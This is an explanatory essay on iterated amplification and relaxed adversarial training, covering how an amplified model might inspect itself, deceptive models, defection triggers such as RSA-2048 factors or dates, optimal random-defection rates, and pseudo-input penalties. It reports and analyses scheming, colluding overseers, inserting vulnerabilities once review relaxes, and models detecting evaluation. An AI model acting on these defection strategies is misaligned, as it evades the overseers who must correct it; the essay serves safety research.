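# Safety guarantees when a model is overseen by an amplified version of itself

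## A model, its amplified version, and why one would check the other

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge without help. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and developers train the model to produce those answers on its own. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model. Paul Christiano proposed the idea, and OpenAI, where he worked at the time, published the first experiments with it in 2018. In some versions, the person and the copies also inspect the model for signs that it might one day do something catastrophic. It is unclear how much this inspection is worth, because copies of the model being inspected do most of the inspecting.

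### One round, and then many

M denotes the model and Amp(M) its amplified version. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. Amp(M) therefore combines a human with M, and M is the part that developers can copy.

Take a question that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use as their example: which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better? An AI that imitated human verdicts on this would inherit human errors. An AI that learned from how transit systems turn out would have to wait about ten years for each new data point. But a person can split the question into three:

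- Which design would be more useful?
- Which would cost less in total?
- What could go wrong with each?

Suppose the starting model, M₀, gives passable answers to modest questions and poor answers to large ones. Three copies of M₀ each answer one sub-question. The person reads the three answers and chooses, say, the second design. In combining the answers, the person makes value judgements, such as how much risk is worth how much money. This process is called amplification, and the person and the three copies together are Amp(M₀).

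The developers store the question with its final answer, do the same for many other questions, and train the model to give the stored answers directly, without a person or sub-questions, in a process called distillation. The resulting model, M₁, does in one step roughly what took one person and three copies of M₀. In the next round, the person consults M₁, and Amp(M₁) can answer questions that Amp(M₀) could not. If distillation lost nothing, Amp(M₁) would be equivalent to four people and nine copies of M₀, and Amp(M₂) to thirteen people and twenty-seven copies. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the end product, if all goes well, as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

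The separate rounds are a simplification, because amplification and distillation run in parallel in their implementation. M starts out answering at random, so the person is effectively working alone at first. M is then trained toward a target that improves as M does and stays just ahead of it. Splitting the work among copies doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, the one can still learn from them.

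Two details of the procedure matter a good deal for safety. First, the developers also train a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this predictor, rather than the person, generates most of the training data. Second, the developers train M only on questions and final answers, not on the steps in between. Christiano and colleagues point out that M may therefore come to solve the task in a totally different way, which they count as an advantage because working in pieces is often wasteful. Anyone can read the sub-questions and sub-answers that passed between the person and the copies, but this record of how Amp(M) reached an answer is no evidence of how M reaches the same one.

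Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. If each Hugh passes his question on unchanged, no one ever answers it, so the arrangement is useful only when every Hugh passes on smaller questions than the one he received and answers the smallest himself. In the discussion below the post, Christiano granted that without this condition the definition fits a whole class of processes, some of them possibly bad, and that someone would have to rule the bad ones out.

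Nobody knows how capable HCH would be. Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, might get from no calculus to general relativity. The commenter who had asked him replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Nobody can build HCH, because reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, as Hubinger notes, but it is useful for defining the target of the imitation.

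### What the 2018 experiment tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, M had to compute where an element ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 elements is applied up to 64 times. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The other three were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

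A short hand-written program took the place of the person. It handled the shuffling problem by halving. To learn where an element lands after 32 applications, it asked M where the element lands after 16, then where *that* element lands after another 16. The program got correct answers directly only for the most basic facts, such as where one application sends an element, and relied on M for everything else. The problems began at size 8 and grew towards 64 as M's accuracy passed 85% at each size.

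For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the correct answers. The network trained by amplification learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answer to a full problem. Its learning was at worst modestly slower and took about twice the computation per question. Amplification required less expert effort, calling the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples.

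That is a real result about capability, since it shows that a model can learn a task its teacher only knows how to break up. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, called the idea very preliminary and left the use of actual people to later work.

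The experiment provided no evidence about safety. Its small domains contained no behaviour that could count as catastrophic, only mistakes such as a wrong distance in a network, and nothing in the set-up inspected M. The link to safety was an argument about training targets. When developers can't measure what they want, they train on something correlated with it, and a capable system can increase that substitute at the expense of what they want. For example, a system trained on user satisfaction could raise it by manipulating users. A better training signal for hard tasks would remove some of the need for substitutes.

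### Two signals, and why the first does not secure the second

The 2018 model learned from one signal, which in effect trained it to match Amp(M)'s answers. Amp(M) answers the same question as M, and the training process penalises M for the difference. Hubinger's 2020 overview adds a second signal, which trains M to be judged acceptable when Amp(M) inspects it. Acceptable here means never catastrophically bad, though possibly mistaken or useless. Amp(M) is asked about M itself, and the penalty is Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance that M will cause a catastrophe.

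Hubinger describes two ways of using the inspection. Developers can run it at intervals and stop if it finds a problem, but by then a deceptive model may have had time to hide the evidence. Or they can train M on the verdict continuously, which might steer it away from deception before it starts. However, with continuous training M may learn to pass the inspection without being safe, which would only make it harder to interpret.

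The first signal doesn't make the second unnecessary, even if M gives the same sensible answers as Amp(M). Training selects a model by its outputs on the training questions, and many different internal workings produce the same outputs there. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguished the loss function that developers train a model on from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. When the two differ, the model is *inner misaligned*.

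*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to walk through mazes and earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and no amount of training on those mazes can distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the doors, or it may skillfully make its way to the red objects. That skill makes the mistake worse than an ordinary error, because a system that broke down in unfamiliar mazes would do much less harm.

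A *deceptive model* is a harder case than the agent in the maze, which is unaware that anything is wrong. A deceptive model has aims its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the 2019 post in which Hubinger worked out the inspection scheme in detail, gives the basic reason to expect one: a model that learns what the training process rewards could start to look aligned before training had changed its actual objective, and so survive training with that objective intact.

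*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's research plans, gives a more everyday version. Programmers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes they use, and it learns to aim for getting its changes used rather than for writing good code. While reviewers are watching closely, it mostly has to write good code to achieve this. Once the developers trust it and relax their oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

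On the transit question, a model that has learned to weigh the designs as the person would has zero imitation loss, and so does a deceptive model that gives the expected answer because doing so gets it through training. Imitation loss can't distinguish the two, even in principle, as long as it compares only answers to training questions. An overseer that inspects M might distinguish them, because it can also examine M's internals or its likely behaviour in situations that never came up in training.

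Researchers dispute how likely deceptive models are, and the case for them still rests mostly on arguments about mechanisms. Shah and colleagues call deceptive models the risk that concerns them most. They think it very likely that more capable models will plan, and that training will reward some misaligned goal. They doubt the next step, in which a model generalises to an unwanted *long-term* goal. They rate that pathway anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and wrote in April 2025 that they had yet to observe it. An overseer who wants a guarantee can't rely much on the lower end of that range.

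### Why build the overseer from the model

A human inspector is too weak here because people struggle to judge systems more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone trying to say how good a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is. Volume can also defeat a human inspector. Even expert lawyers, for example, would need a very long time to verify a legal contract of several thousand pages. These limits matter more than usual with a deceptive model, because it can hide things in whatever the person fails to understand.

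Another option is to use a separate AI that is capable enough to oversee M. Hubinger considered training a separate system to look for M's failures in a 2019 post, but noted that yet another system would be needed to guarantee that this one is acceptable. Giving the separate system a narrow task, such as proving theorems, could partly solve this problem, because its training data may not be rich enough for it to learn complex deception. Guaranteeing it might then be easier than guaranteeing M. This reasoning doesn't apply to a general-purpose overseer. Shah and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI judge could collude with the system it is judging and fail to flag bad behaviour.

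Amp(M) looks attractive by comparison because it combines several copies of M with a person who directs them, and it becomes more capable as M does. On AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, a researcher on the related method of debate, described the aim as an overseer that knows everything the model knows, and copies of the model are the natural source of that knowledge.

The overseer's advantage in strength is less secure than it sounds, though. Hubinger's overview notes that if the overseer inspects M whenever the target changes, the overseer is always at least as strong as anything M was trained to imitate. But M can still become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and it has to compress in this way for the method to be computationally practical. Even an overseer stronger than M could fail to detect a bad intention if hiding one turns out to be easier than finding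 one.

Google DeepMind now uses the term *amplified oversight* for a group of methods that includes iterated amplification, debate (two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge), AI-written critiques and a few others. For the thousand-page contract, a second AI finds the suspicious lines and a human lawyer reads only those. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a human could give if that human understood all the reasons the system produced an output and could reflect without limit on the correct decision. They will focus their own work on debate.

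This is a demanding standard, but it applies to one input and one output at a time. Shah and colleagues use amplified oversight to address *specification gaming*, where a model exploits a flaw in what its developers reward. For *goal misgeneralisation*, where the reward was right on every training input but the model still learned the wrong goal, as in the red-door example, they propose other measures, chiefly training on a wider range of inputs and monitoring after release. The inspection in Hubinger's scheme has to do more than amplified oversight is meant to do, because it must judge how M will behave on inputs M has not yet seen.

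## What counts as acceptable behaviour, and what a guarantee promises

An overseer that has to predict how M will behave needs a more exact standard than "never catastrophically bad". Christiano defined *acceptability* by what it has to achieve, leaving its content open. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives his two conditions:

- If M always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be content.
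- Requiring M to behave acceptably at all times makes a hard task only a little harder.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. Any model would meet a standard that accepted all behaviour, but that standard would protect no one. If only perfect answers were acceptable, developers could be content with M but could probably never train it. The proposal needs a standard between these extremes that meets both conditions, and nobody has shown that one exists.

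### Four cases

Suppose M recommends the second transit design, and it ends up costing a third more than M estimated. This honest mistake is acceptable, and so is a model that answers "I don't know" to every question. Because a model can be acceptable without being useful, the first condition also mentions average reward, and ordinary training has to make M useful.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, though, as when a self-driving car stops steering on a motorway. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), an earlier attempt to formalise the problem, avoids this difficulty by assuming that some policy never leads to a catastrophe, whatever happens. Where that assumption fails, there is no acceptable M to find.

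In the same post, Christiano calls a catastrophe an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A judge reads the record of what the agent observed and did, and marks it catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations that people have a right to expect it to handle. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce the bad outcome whatever the agent does, so no agent would count as safe. The commenter suggested asking whether the actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad. But then the verdict depends on what the agent knew, and a judge who knows less than M could mistake sabotage for bad luck.

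The coding system described earlier acts competently against the user's interest when it inserts its vulnerability. This is the central example of unacceptable behaviour, even if the rest of the code works and the reviewers are pleased with it. Christiano wanted a team of people and AI to act as the judge, so that it could catch such behaviour in a powerful system. Amp(M) fills that role here.

A slightly wrong estimate of what people want is harder to classify. Suppose M estimates the preferences of a city's residents and slightly underweights quiet streets. If M then chooses between two ordinary transit designs, the error barely matters. If M searches every possible design for the one with the highest estimated score, it will tend to find designs that score well because of the error, such as one that ruins dozens of residential streets to save each rider thirty seconds. The error was unintentional,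 but it leads a capable system to work against the residents.

### Malign and benign failure

Christiano distinguishes two ways for a system to fail. In a *benign* failure, the system performs badly in a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically or be exploited by an attacker, but it doesn't systematically work against human values. In a *malign* failure, the system remains competent and applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. The inflated cost estimate is benign and the vulnerability is malign. The residential streets are somewhere in between, and Christiano uses a similar example to show that the line isn't always crisp. He hoped to sharpen the line by training systems to accept correction instead of acting on a guess about what people want, but called this hope highly speculative.

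Christiano's optimism about guarantees concerns malign failures. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign ones in the worst case. Ruling out malign failures therefore doesn't ensure that a model's behaviour is acceptable. If a car hits a pedestrian because its camera misread a shadow, the failure is benign, but the result is the same kind of catastrophe as in Christiano's 2016 example. A certificate that M will never turn its abilities against people would be very valuable, but it wouldn't cover this accident. Anyone who puts M in charge of something dangerous also needs ordinary safety engineering.

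The narrower aim makes the second condition easier to believe. Christiano measures the burden of acceptability by how much larger a model must be to do its task and also behave acceptably on every input. He expected the extra size to be modest because the model can stay very far from anything irreversible. M can compare transit designs without coming close to sabotaging its overseers, so it doesn't need to know exactly where sabotage begins.

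This argument is more convincing for transit planning than for the largest tasks people might give an AI. If M is helping to prevent a nuclear war, a subtle error almost anywhere in its reasoning could be catastrophic, so M can't stay safe just by avoiding a distinct set of dangerous actions. Experience with adversaries is also discouraging. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* expected that full robustness would be impossible for language models with the techniques then available, and that even a fairly restricted adversary would defeat any model that kept good accuracy. That prediction doesn't refute Christiano, because it concerned a narrower and more exacting test than "don't turn against your overseers", but it does suggest that "only a little harder" needs evidence for each proposed standard.

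### Corrigibility, non-deception and myopia

Hubinger names three properties that developers might want acceptability to include: corrigibility, non-deception and myopia.

A *corrigible* system lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. Some researchers use the word only for a system that doesn't interfere with its off switch. Others, including Christiano, mean a broader disposition to keep people informed and in control. Corrigibility fits the first condition well, since developers can fix most other faults if the system lets them. The commenter on *Learning with catastrophes* doubted that anyone needs to train against catastrophes separately, because even a corrigible agent of fairly low ability would know enough to avoid them. But a corrigible model can do something irreversible before anyone objects. It will also carry out a terrible instruction unless its overseers withdraw it.

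Non-deception is a narrower standard, which requires only that a model never try to give its overseers false beliefs. Such a model can't hide a bad plan from them, which makes every other fault easier to catch. But it can still carry out the plan openly, and in deployment there may be nobody watching who could stop it.

Myopia means that a model cares only about the answer or task in front of it, so it has no later aim that it could serve by behaving well now. It may still do harm within a single answer, for instance by persuading a reader of something false because persuasive answers earn more reward. Myopia is also hard to check, because M's answers in training don't show whether M is myopic.

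Corrigibility comes closest to satisfying Christiano's first condition on its own, but it would still need a rule against irreversible actions. The other two do more to make an overseer's verdict trustworthy than to define what the overseer is judging.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An acceptability guarantee for a given standard is a justified bound, ε, on the chance that M ever violates that standard in deployment. The bound's usefulness depends on which inputs it covers.

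The weaker guarantee, called *average-case*, covers only inputs that are independent and identically distributed (*iid*). This means that each deployment input comes from the same source as the training inputs, and no input affects the next. Hubinger notes that developers who simply penalise unacceptable behaviour in training get at most this guarantee. It no longer applies if the inputs come from a different source, whereas a *worst-case* guarantee still does.

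Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that good average performance is enough when no single action can be catastrophic, because developers can correct errors as they appear, but that developers must also avoid the worst failures when one action can be catastrophic. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, harmful events largely uncontrolled. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives another reason to consider the worst case, which doesn't depend on failures being rare. It describes ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden tricks. The AI will probably find a trick they miss, because it chooses its proposals with their scrutiny in mind, and the average proposal reveals little about the one it chooses.

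### What a clean training record is worth

The average-case guarantee is still worth working out because it shows how much we can learn from good behaviour alone. Suppose M behaves acceptably in all n steps of training, then runs for m steps in deployment. Assume that M has a fixed chance of failing at each step, and that before training every value of this chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely (a *uniform prior*).

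Picture the unknown failure rate as a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each step drops another random point on the line, and M fails at that step if the point lands to the left of the failure rate. M never failed in training, so the failure rate lies to the left of all n training points. M fails in deployment if at least one of the m deployment points lies further left still. There are m + n + 1 points in all, and each is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

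ε = m/(m + n + 1).

With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, this is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. With a million of each, it is almost exactly 50%. If users ask a hundred million questions of a model that passed a million tests, it is 99%. The record offers real protection only when deployment is much shorter than training, which isn't the case for popular products.

The two periods differ in whether people can recover from a failure. Hubinger argues that developers can't avoid the problem by training M continuously while people use it. This doesn't shrink m, because M will still meet situations where a mistake is permanent. By the same reasoning, a laboratory failure that nobody can undo belongs in m.

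Hubinger acknowledges that the uniform prior is pessimistic, and the estimated chance of failure depends heavily on the choice of prior. Suppose someone instead starts with a 50% belief that M never fails and spreads the other 50% evenly over the possible failure rates. After a million clean training steps, they would put the chance of a failure in the next million at about one in two million, compared with one in two under the uniform prior. The training record is the same in both calculations, so all the extra confidence comes from the initial belief that M might be perfectly safe. If the model may be deceptive, the guarantee has to justify that belief and cannot assume it.

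### A model that fails on purpose

Almost the same numbers apply to a deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment. Such a model can only defect at random, and it succeeds only if its first defection comes after training. It will be caught during training if it defects too often, and it may never defect at all if its defection rate is too low.

Let p be the chance that the model behaves at each step. It gets what it wants if it behaves for all n training steps, which has probability pⁿ, and then defects at least once in m deployment steps, which has probability 1 − pᵐ. The model's best p maximises the product pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). Setting the derivative to zero gives pᵐ = n/(m + n), so the chance that it defects in deployment is

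1 − pᵐ = m/(m + n).

This differs from the earlier result only by the 1 in the denominator. With a million training steps and 10,000 in deployment, the model's best plan is to defect about once in a million steps. It then has a 37% chance of getting through training and, if it does, a 1% chance of defecting in deployment. The whole plan has under a 0.4% chance of succeeding, so a long training period is a strong defence against this opponent.

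*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* proposes keeping the system unsure whether it is in training or deployment, so that it must either act in ways it expects people to accept or, at worst, defect at random.

### When harm takes more than one failure

Some systems can survive a single failure. Suppose harm requires d failures, which can occur anywhere in deployment. Then harm can occur only if the d leftmost points in the picture above are all deployment points. The probability of this is m/(m + n + 1) times (m − 1)/(m + n), and so on for d factors. Each factor is close to ε when d is small, so the product is about εᵈ. With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, the risk of one failure is about 1%, and the risk of two is about one in 10,000.

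If the failures have to be consecutive, the risk falls much further, because a second failure counts only if it comes immediately after the first. Under the same assumptions, the risk of two failures in a row is roughly 2m/n², or one in fifty million.

Hubinger estimated these risks numerically. He had a computer search for the per-step failure rate that makes a clean training record followed by disaster most likely, which is the rate the random defector would choose, and then fitted formulas to the results. The fitted formula is εᵈ · 2^((d − 1)(d + 6)/10) for failures anywhere and εᵈ · m¹⁻ᵈ · 2^((d − 1)(d + 4)/3) for consecutive failures.

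A short calculation can check both fits when m is much smaller than n. The most dangerous failure rate is then about d/n per step, which gives an average of dm/n failures in deployment. The chance of d or more failures is roughly (dm/n)ᵈ/d!, and since ε is about m/n, this is εᵈ times dᵈ/d!. A run of d failures can begin at any of about m places, each with probability (d/n)ᵈ, so the chance of a run is roughly εᵈ times m¹⁻ᵈ times dᵈ. The table compares the last factor of the two expressions.

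| Failures needed (d) | Anywhere: calculated | Anywhere: fitted | Consecutive: calculated | Consecutive: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| 5 | 26 | 21 | 3,125 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 65 | 64 | 46,656 | 104,032 |

The fits are good for small d but become too high as d grows. At d = 10, the first is about eight times too high and the second about 440 times. Both errors are on the cautious side, and neither changes the conclusion that requiring several failures helps enormously.

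It helps only if the failures are independent. Two copies of M that check each other's work share every flaw in M, so an input that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. A deceptive model that had failed once would also have strong reason to keep failing. And d may be small. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work on high-stakes reliability, said on AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that a capable system could do irrecoverable harm in only a few actions.

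These formulas also give every failure the same weight. Hubinger notes that even on iid inputs, a model may be more likely to defect when the input matters more to it. If defection also does the most damage on those inputs, a low overall failure rate is less reassuring than it looks.

### When M can tell training from deployment

All of this assumes that M fails at the same rate in deployment as in training. A model that recognises deployment can behave perfectly throughout training and defect at the first opportunity afterwards. Its training record then contains no information about its failures in deployment, however large n is. According to Hubinger, a real iid guarantee seems to require no detectable difference between training and deployment inputs, while a deceptive model is actively looking for one.

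Even unreliable recognition of deployment can greatly increase the risk. Suppose M flags 1% of training inputs and 50% of deployment inputs as suspected deployment, and defects at random only on flagged inputs. Of a million training steps, only 10,000 now test M on inputs where it might defect, while 5,000 of 10,000 deployment steps expose people to a possible defection. With these numbers, m/(m + n) is 5,000/15,000, so the risk rises from 1% to one in three.

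Current models can make this kind of distinction to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. These early-2025 models were answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show that a model would act on its guess. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The models they tested often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and experiments that varied this belief found less covert misbehaviour when the models held it than when they didn't. Both studies compare tests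 with real use, while the formulas compare training with deployment, but they undermine the same assumption.

Hubinger suggests trying to restore the iid condition by using M only on inputs that M itself would consider likely in training, or by training M to "forget" any differences it has noticed. Both ideas require the overseer to read M's beliefs about its own situation, and even if they worked, they would only bring back the average-case numbers above. A record of good behaviour can't provide a worst-case guarantee, because such a guarantee must also cover failures triggered by inputs that nobody can produce during training.

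## Pseudo-inputs and the penalty for unacceptable behaviour

In *adversarial training*, an adversary, which may be a person or another model, searches for unusual inputs on which M behaves unacceptably. The developers train M to behave better on those inputs, and then the search starts again. If the adversary eventually finds no more such inputs, the developers hope that none remain.

This hope is weak if each failure is harder to find than the last. Christiano gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, so doubling the search time finds only about one more failure. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, and it will keep producing situations that the search never reached.

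### Triggers that an adversary can't produce

Some failures can't be found by an adversary, however long it searches. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as part of a factoring challenge, that is the product of two primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes. Christiano imagined a model M that behaves well until it sees them in its input and badly from then on. M can recognise the primes without knowing them in advance, by multiplying any two large numbers it sees and comparing the result with RSA-2048. But an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input, even if it understood M perfectly and knew the trigger. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and M would then encounter them in deployment.

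This trigger stands for any condition that is easier to check than to bring about, though nobody expects a model to use this exact one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives two other examples. One is the date. If M learned from a lot of web text, the date is a simple clue to whether training is over. A model that waits for a certain date needs no cryptography, and the date is sure to arrive. An adversary can easily type a future date at the top of a prompt, but if M also checks whether the news fits the date, the adversary has to invent convincing news for a year that hasn't happened yet.

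The other is a trigger that may not exist, such as a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. Developers might help the adversary by asking it only to *prove* that some bad input exists. That works for RSA-2048, because mathematicians know the number isn't prime and so must have factors, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows whether a proof exists.

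### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. The description is called a *pseudo-input*. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. Formally, a pseudo-input α is a test that any input x passes or fails, and α(x) means that x fits the description.

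Christiano had two requirements for the set of allowed descriptions. It should still be "easy enough" for M never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and if M does behave unacceptably on one, the adversary should be able to find it easily. These requirements are in tension because a richer language of descriptions helps the adversary but also gives M more descriptions on which it must behave acceptably.

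The adversary may propose "an input that contains X", but not "the set of inputs that would make M murderous", because that description already assumes that M behaves catastrophically. Every model would fail on it, even a perfectly good one, so M can't learn anything from it.

### The first penalty

The scheme uses Amp(M) for both the search and the judgement:

1. The adversary, Adv(M), is Amp(M) answering the question of which pseudo-input is most likely to make M recommend something unacceptable.
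2. The checker, C, is Amp(M) answering yes or no to whether M behaves unacceptably on that pseudo-input.
3. The penalty is C(M, Adv(M)), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The developers add it to M's training loss.

For the RSA-2048 model, Adv(M) would return a description of an input containing the factors. C would have to determine what M does on such an input without running M on one, which it can do only by understanding how M works.

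The adversary still seems to have the harder task, because it must think of a trigger, whereas M only has to recognise one when it arrives. A commenter on the post raised this worry and partly answered it by arguing that a model that plans to defect has usually thought of a trigger already, so an adversary that can see enough of M's reasoning can find it there. This doesn't help if M has no such plan yet and would form one only after learning something new or thinking for longer, because M won't have thought of the trigger either.

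Another commenter objected to putting the check into the training loss at all, because M may learn to pass the check without being safe. In that case, the developers would in effect have trained M to deceive them.

Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before M becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing in M is trying to fool the checker, and the worst outcome is ordinary overfitting, where training exploits accidental flaws in the signal. He thought that problem was solvable. He hoped to use the signal to enforce an easily verified property that rules out deception, such as myopia.

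The reply makes the problem easier, since accidental flaws are less dangerous than an opponent looking for flaws. But the check has to start early in training, run often enough that M can't become deceptive between two checks, and detect the change while M is still bad at hiding it. The reply also gives no assurance about a finished model with an unknown history. Overfitting can still do harm here, because the flaws that training exploits are the cases the checker misses.

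### A penalty that takes likelihood into account

A yes-or-no penalty treats a trigger that M will meet every week and one that it will almost certainly never meet in the same way. It also depends on somebody drawing the line between allowed and forbidden descriptions. Hubinger's main version replaces it with a product of two probabilities:

L = P_M(α(x) | deploy) · P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), deploy).

Here α is the pseudo-input that Adv(M) has found, x is an input drawn from deployment, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. P_M is Amp(M) answering questions about probability. The first factor is the chance that a deployment input fits the description α, and the second is the chance that M misbehaves on an input that does. Adv(M) now looks for the α that maximizes the product.

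This removes most of the need for a list of forbidden descriptions. For the description "an input that would make M want to kill everyone", the second factor is close to 1 for any model. But for a good model the first factor is close to 0, because deployment is very unlikely to contain such an input. The penalty is therefore small for a good model, and large for a bad one if the input is at all likely.

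Asking for these probabilities poses a technical problem because M's behaviour on a given input may follow from its code, and ordinary probability theory gives any fact that could in principle be computed a probability of 0 or 1. Hubinger suggests asking about a bet instead. A contract pays $1 if the input fits α and M misbehaves on it, and refunds the buyer in full if the input doesn't fit α. If Amp(M) would break even at a price of one cent, the second factor is 1%. Developers who consider some unacceptable actions worse than others can replace the probability with an expected amount of harm.

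### An example with numbers

Suppose M writes code for a company, and the unacceptable act is inserting a vulnerability. The adversary considers two triggers: an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, and a request that mentions nobody will review the code. Assume that the two never occur together and that M behaves well on all other inputs. The table gives Amp(M)'s estimates, which we assume for now are correct.

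| Pseudo-input | Inputs that fit, per million | Share on which M misbehaves | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Mentions that there will be no review | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Either of these | 2,001 | 1.04% | 20.9 |

If the adversary can propose only the first two descriptions, it picks the missing review, even though M misbehaves far more reliably on the factors. The penalty is then 20 in a million, while M's real chance of misbehaving on a random deployment input is 20.9 in a million.

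The penalty falls short because the product is, by the definition of conditional probability, the chance that an input fits α *and* makes M misbehave. That can't be larger than the total chance that M misbehaves, so the product is a lower bound on the real risk. The shortfall is the chance that M misbehaves on an input that α leaves out, which here is the 0.9 in a million from RSA-2048. The third description leaves out nothing, so its product equals the real risk.

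Hubinger originally wrote that the approximation is exact only if some α fits exactly the inputs on which M misbehaves. A commenter on the post pointed out that this is too strict. The α that the adversary chose only has to fit every input on which M misbehaves, and it can also fit any number of harmless inputs. In the third row, for example, almost 99% of the requests that fit α get honest code.

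With the correction, the product for the description "any input at all" is exactly the real risk, because every bad input satisfies that description. An adversary that could use it would never need another description. Hubinger arrives at the same point by asking why developers shouldn't drop the adversary and use P_M to answer the whole question directly.

Developers could drop the adversary if P_M were a perfect reasoner. But Amp(M), asked in general how often M will misbehave, may never consider RSA-2048, whereas a question about inputs containing its factors forces Amp(M) to consider that case. Hubinger's reasons for keeping the adversary include that it brings extra information into the system and that developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check. They can also train it separately, rewarding it for finding descriptions under which P_M rates M as likely to misbehave.

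A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk of failure, but the penalty gives only a lower bound. Suppose M has a hundred separate triggers, each contributing one failure per million inputs. An adversary that can describe only one trigger at a time reports a penalty of one in a million, while the real risk is a hundred times that. Training would still help, since it can remove the triggers one after another. But a small final penalty is evidence of safety only if the adversary was able to propose broad descriptions and P_M's answers to them are trustworthy.

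### From one input to a whole deployment

The penalty also concerns a single input, while ε covers everything M does in deployment. At 20.9 failures per million inputs, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent inputs is about 19%. Guaranteeing ε = 1% over the same deployment would require a risk of about one in a million per input. Amp(M) would then have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a ten-in-a-million risk, which few human forecasters would claim they can do.

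Independence is doubtful too, because some triggers can appear in many inputs at once. If someone factored RSA-2048, for example, news coverage would spread the factors widely. Hubinger offers a variant of the penalty for a concrete set of deployment inputs. It multiplies the chance that at least one of them fits α by the chance that at least one satisfies "if it fits α, M misbehaves on it".

Taken literally, the second factor is flawed because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A single input that doesn't fit α therefore makes the factor 1, and almost every deployment contains one. The penalty would then measure only how likely an input that fits α is to appear, regardless of how M behaves on it. The fix is to define the second factor as the probability that some input both fits α and makes M misbehave, given that some input fits α. The product of the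 two factors is then the probability of at least one such failure in the whole deployment, without assuming independence.

### Predicting a deployment that the prediction changes

P_M has to estimate what inputs M will receive in deployment. But those inputs depend on what M is like at the end of training, which depends partly on the pseudo-inputs the adversary proposed. A commenter on the post worried that this circular dependence might have several stable solutions, or none. If the adversary proposes a problematic situation, training works against it and the situation becomes less likely to arise. The adversary then stops proposing it, so training stops working against it and it becomes likely again.

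Part of this also happens in ordinary adversarial training, where a model can relearn an old fault while its developers are fixing a new one. Keeping old pseudo-inputs in the penalty should help with that. The rest matters only as far as M influences the world its inputs come from. That influence is small for a coding assistant for one company but considerable for a model that millions of people consult.

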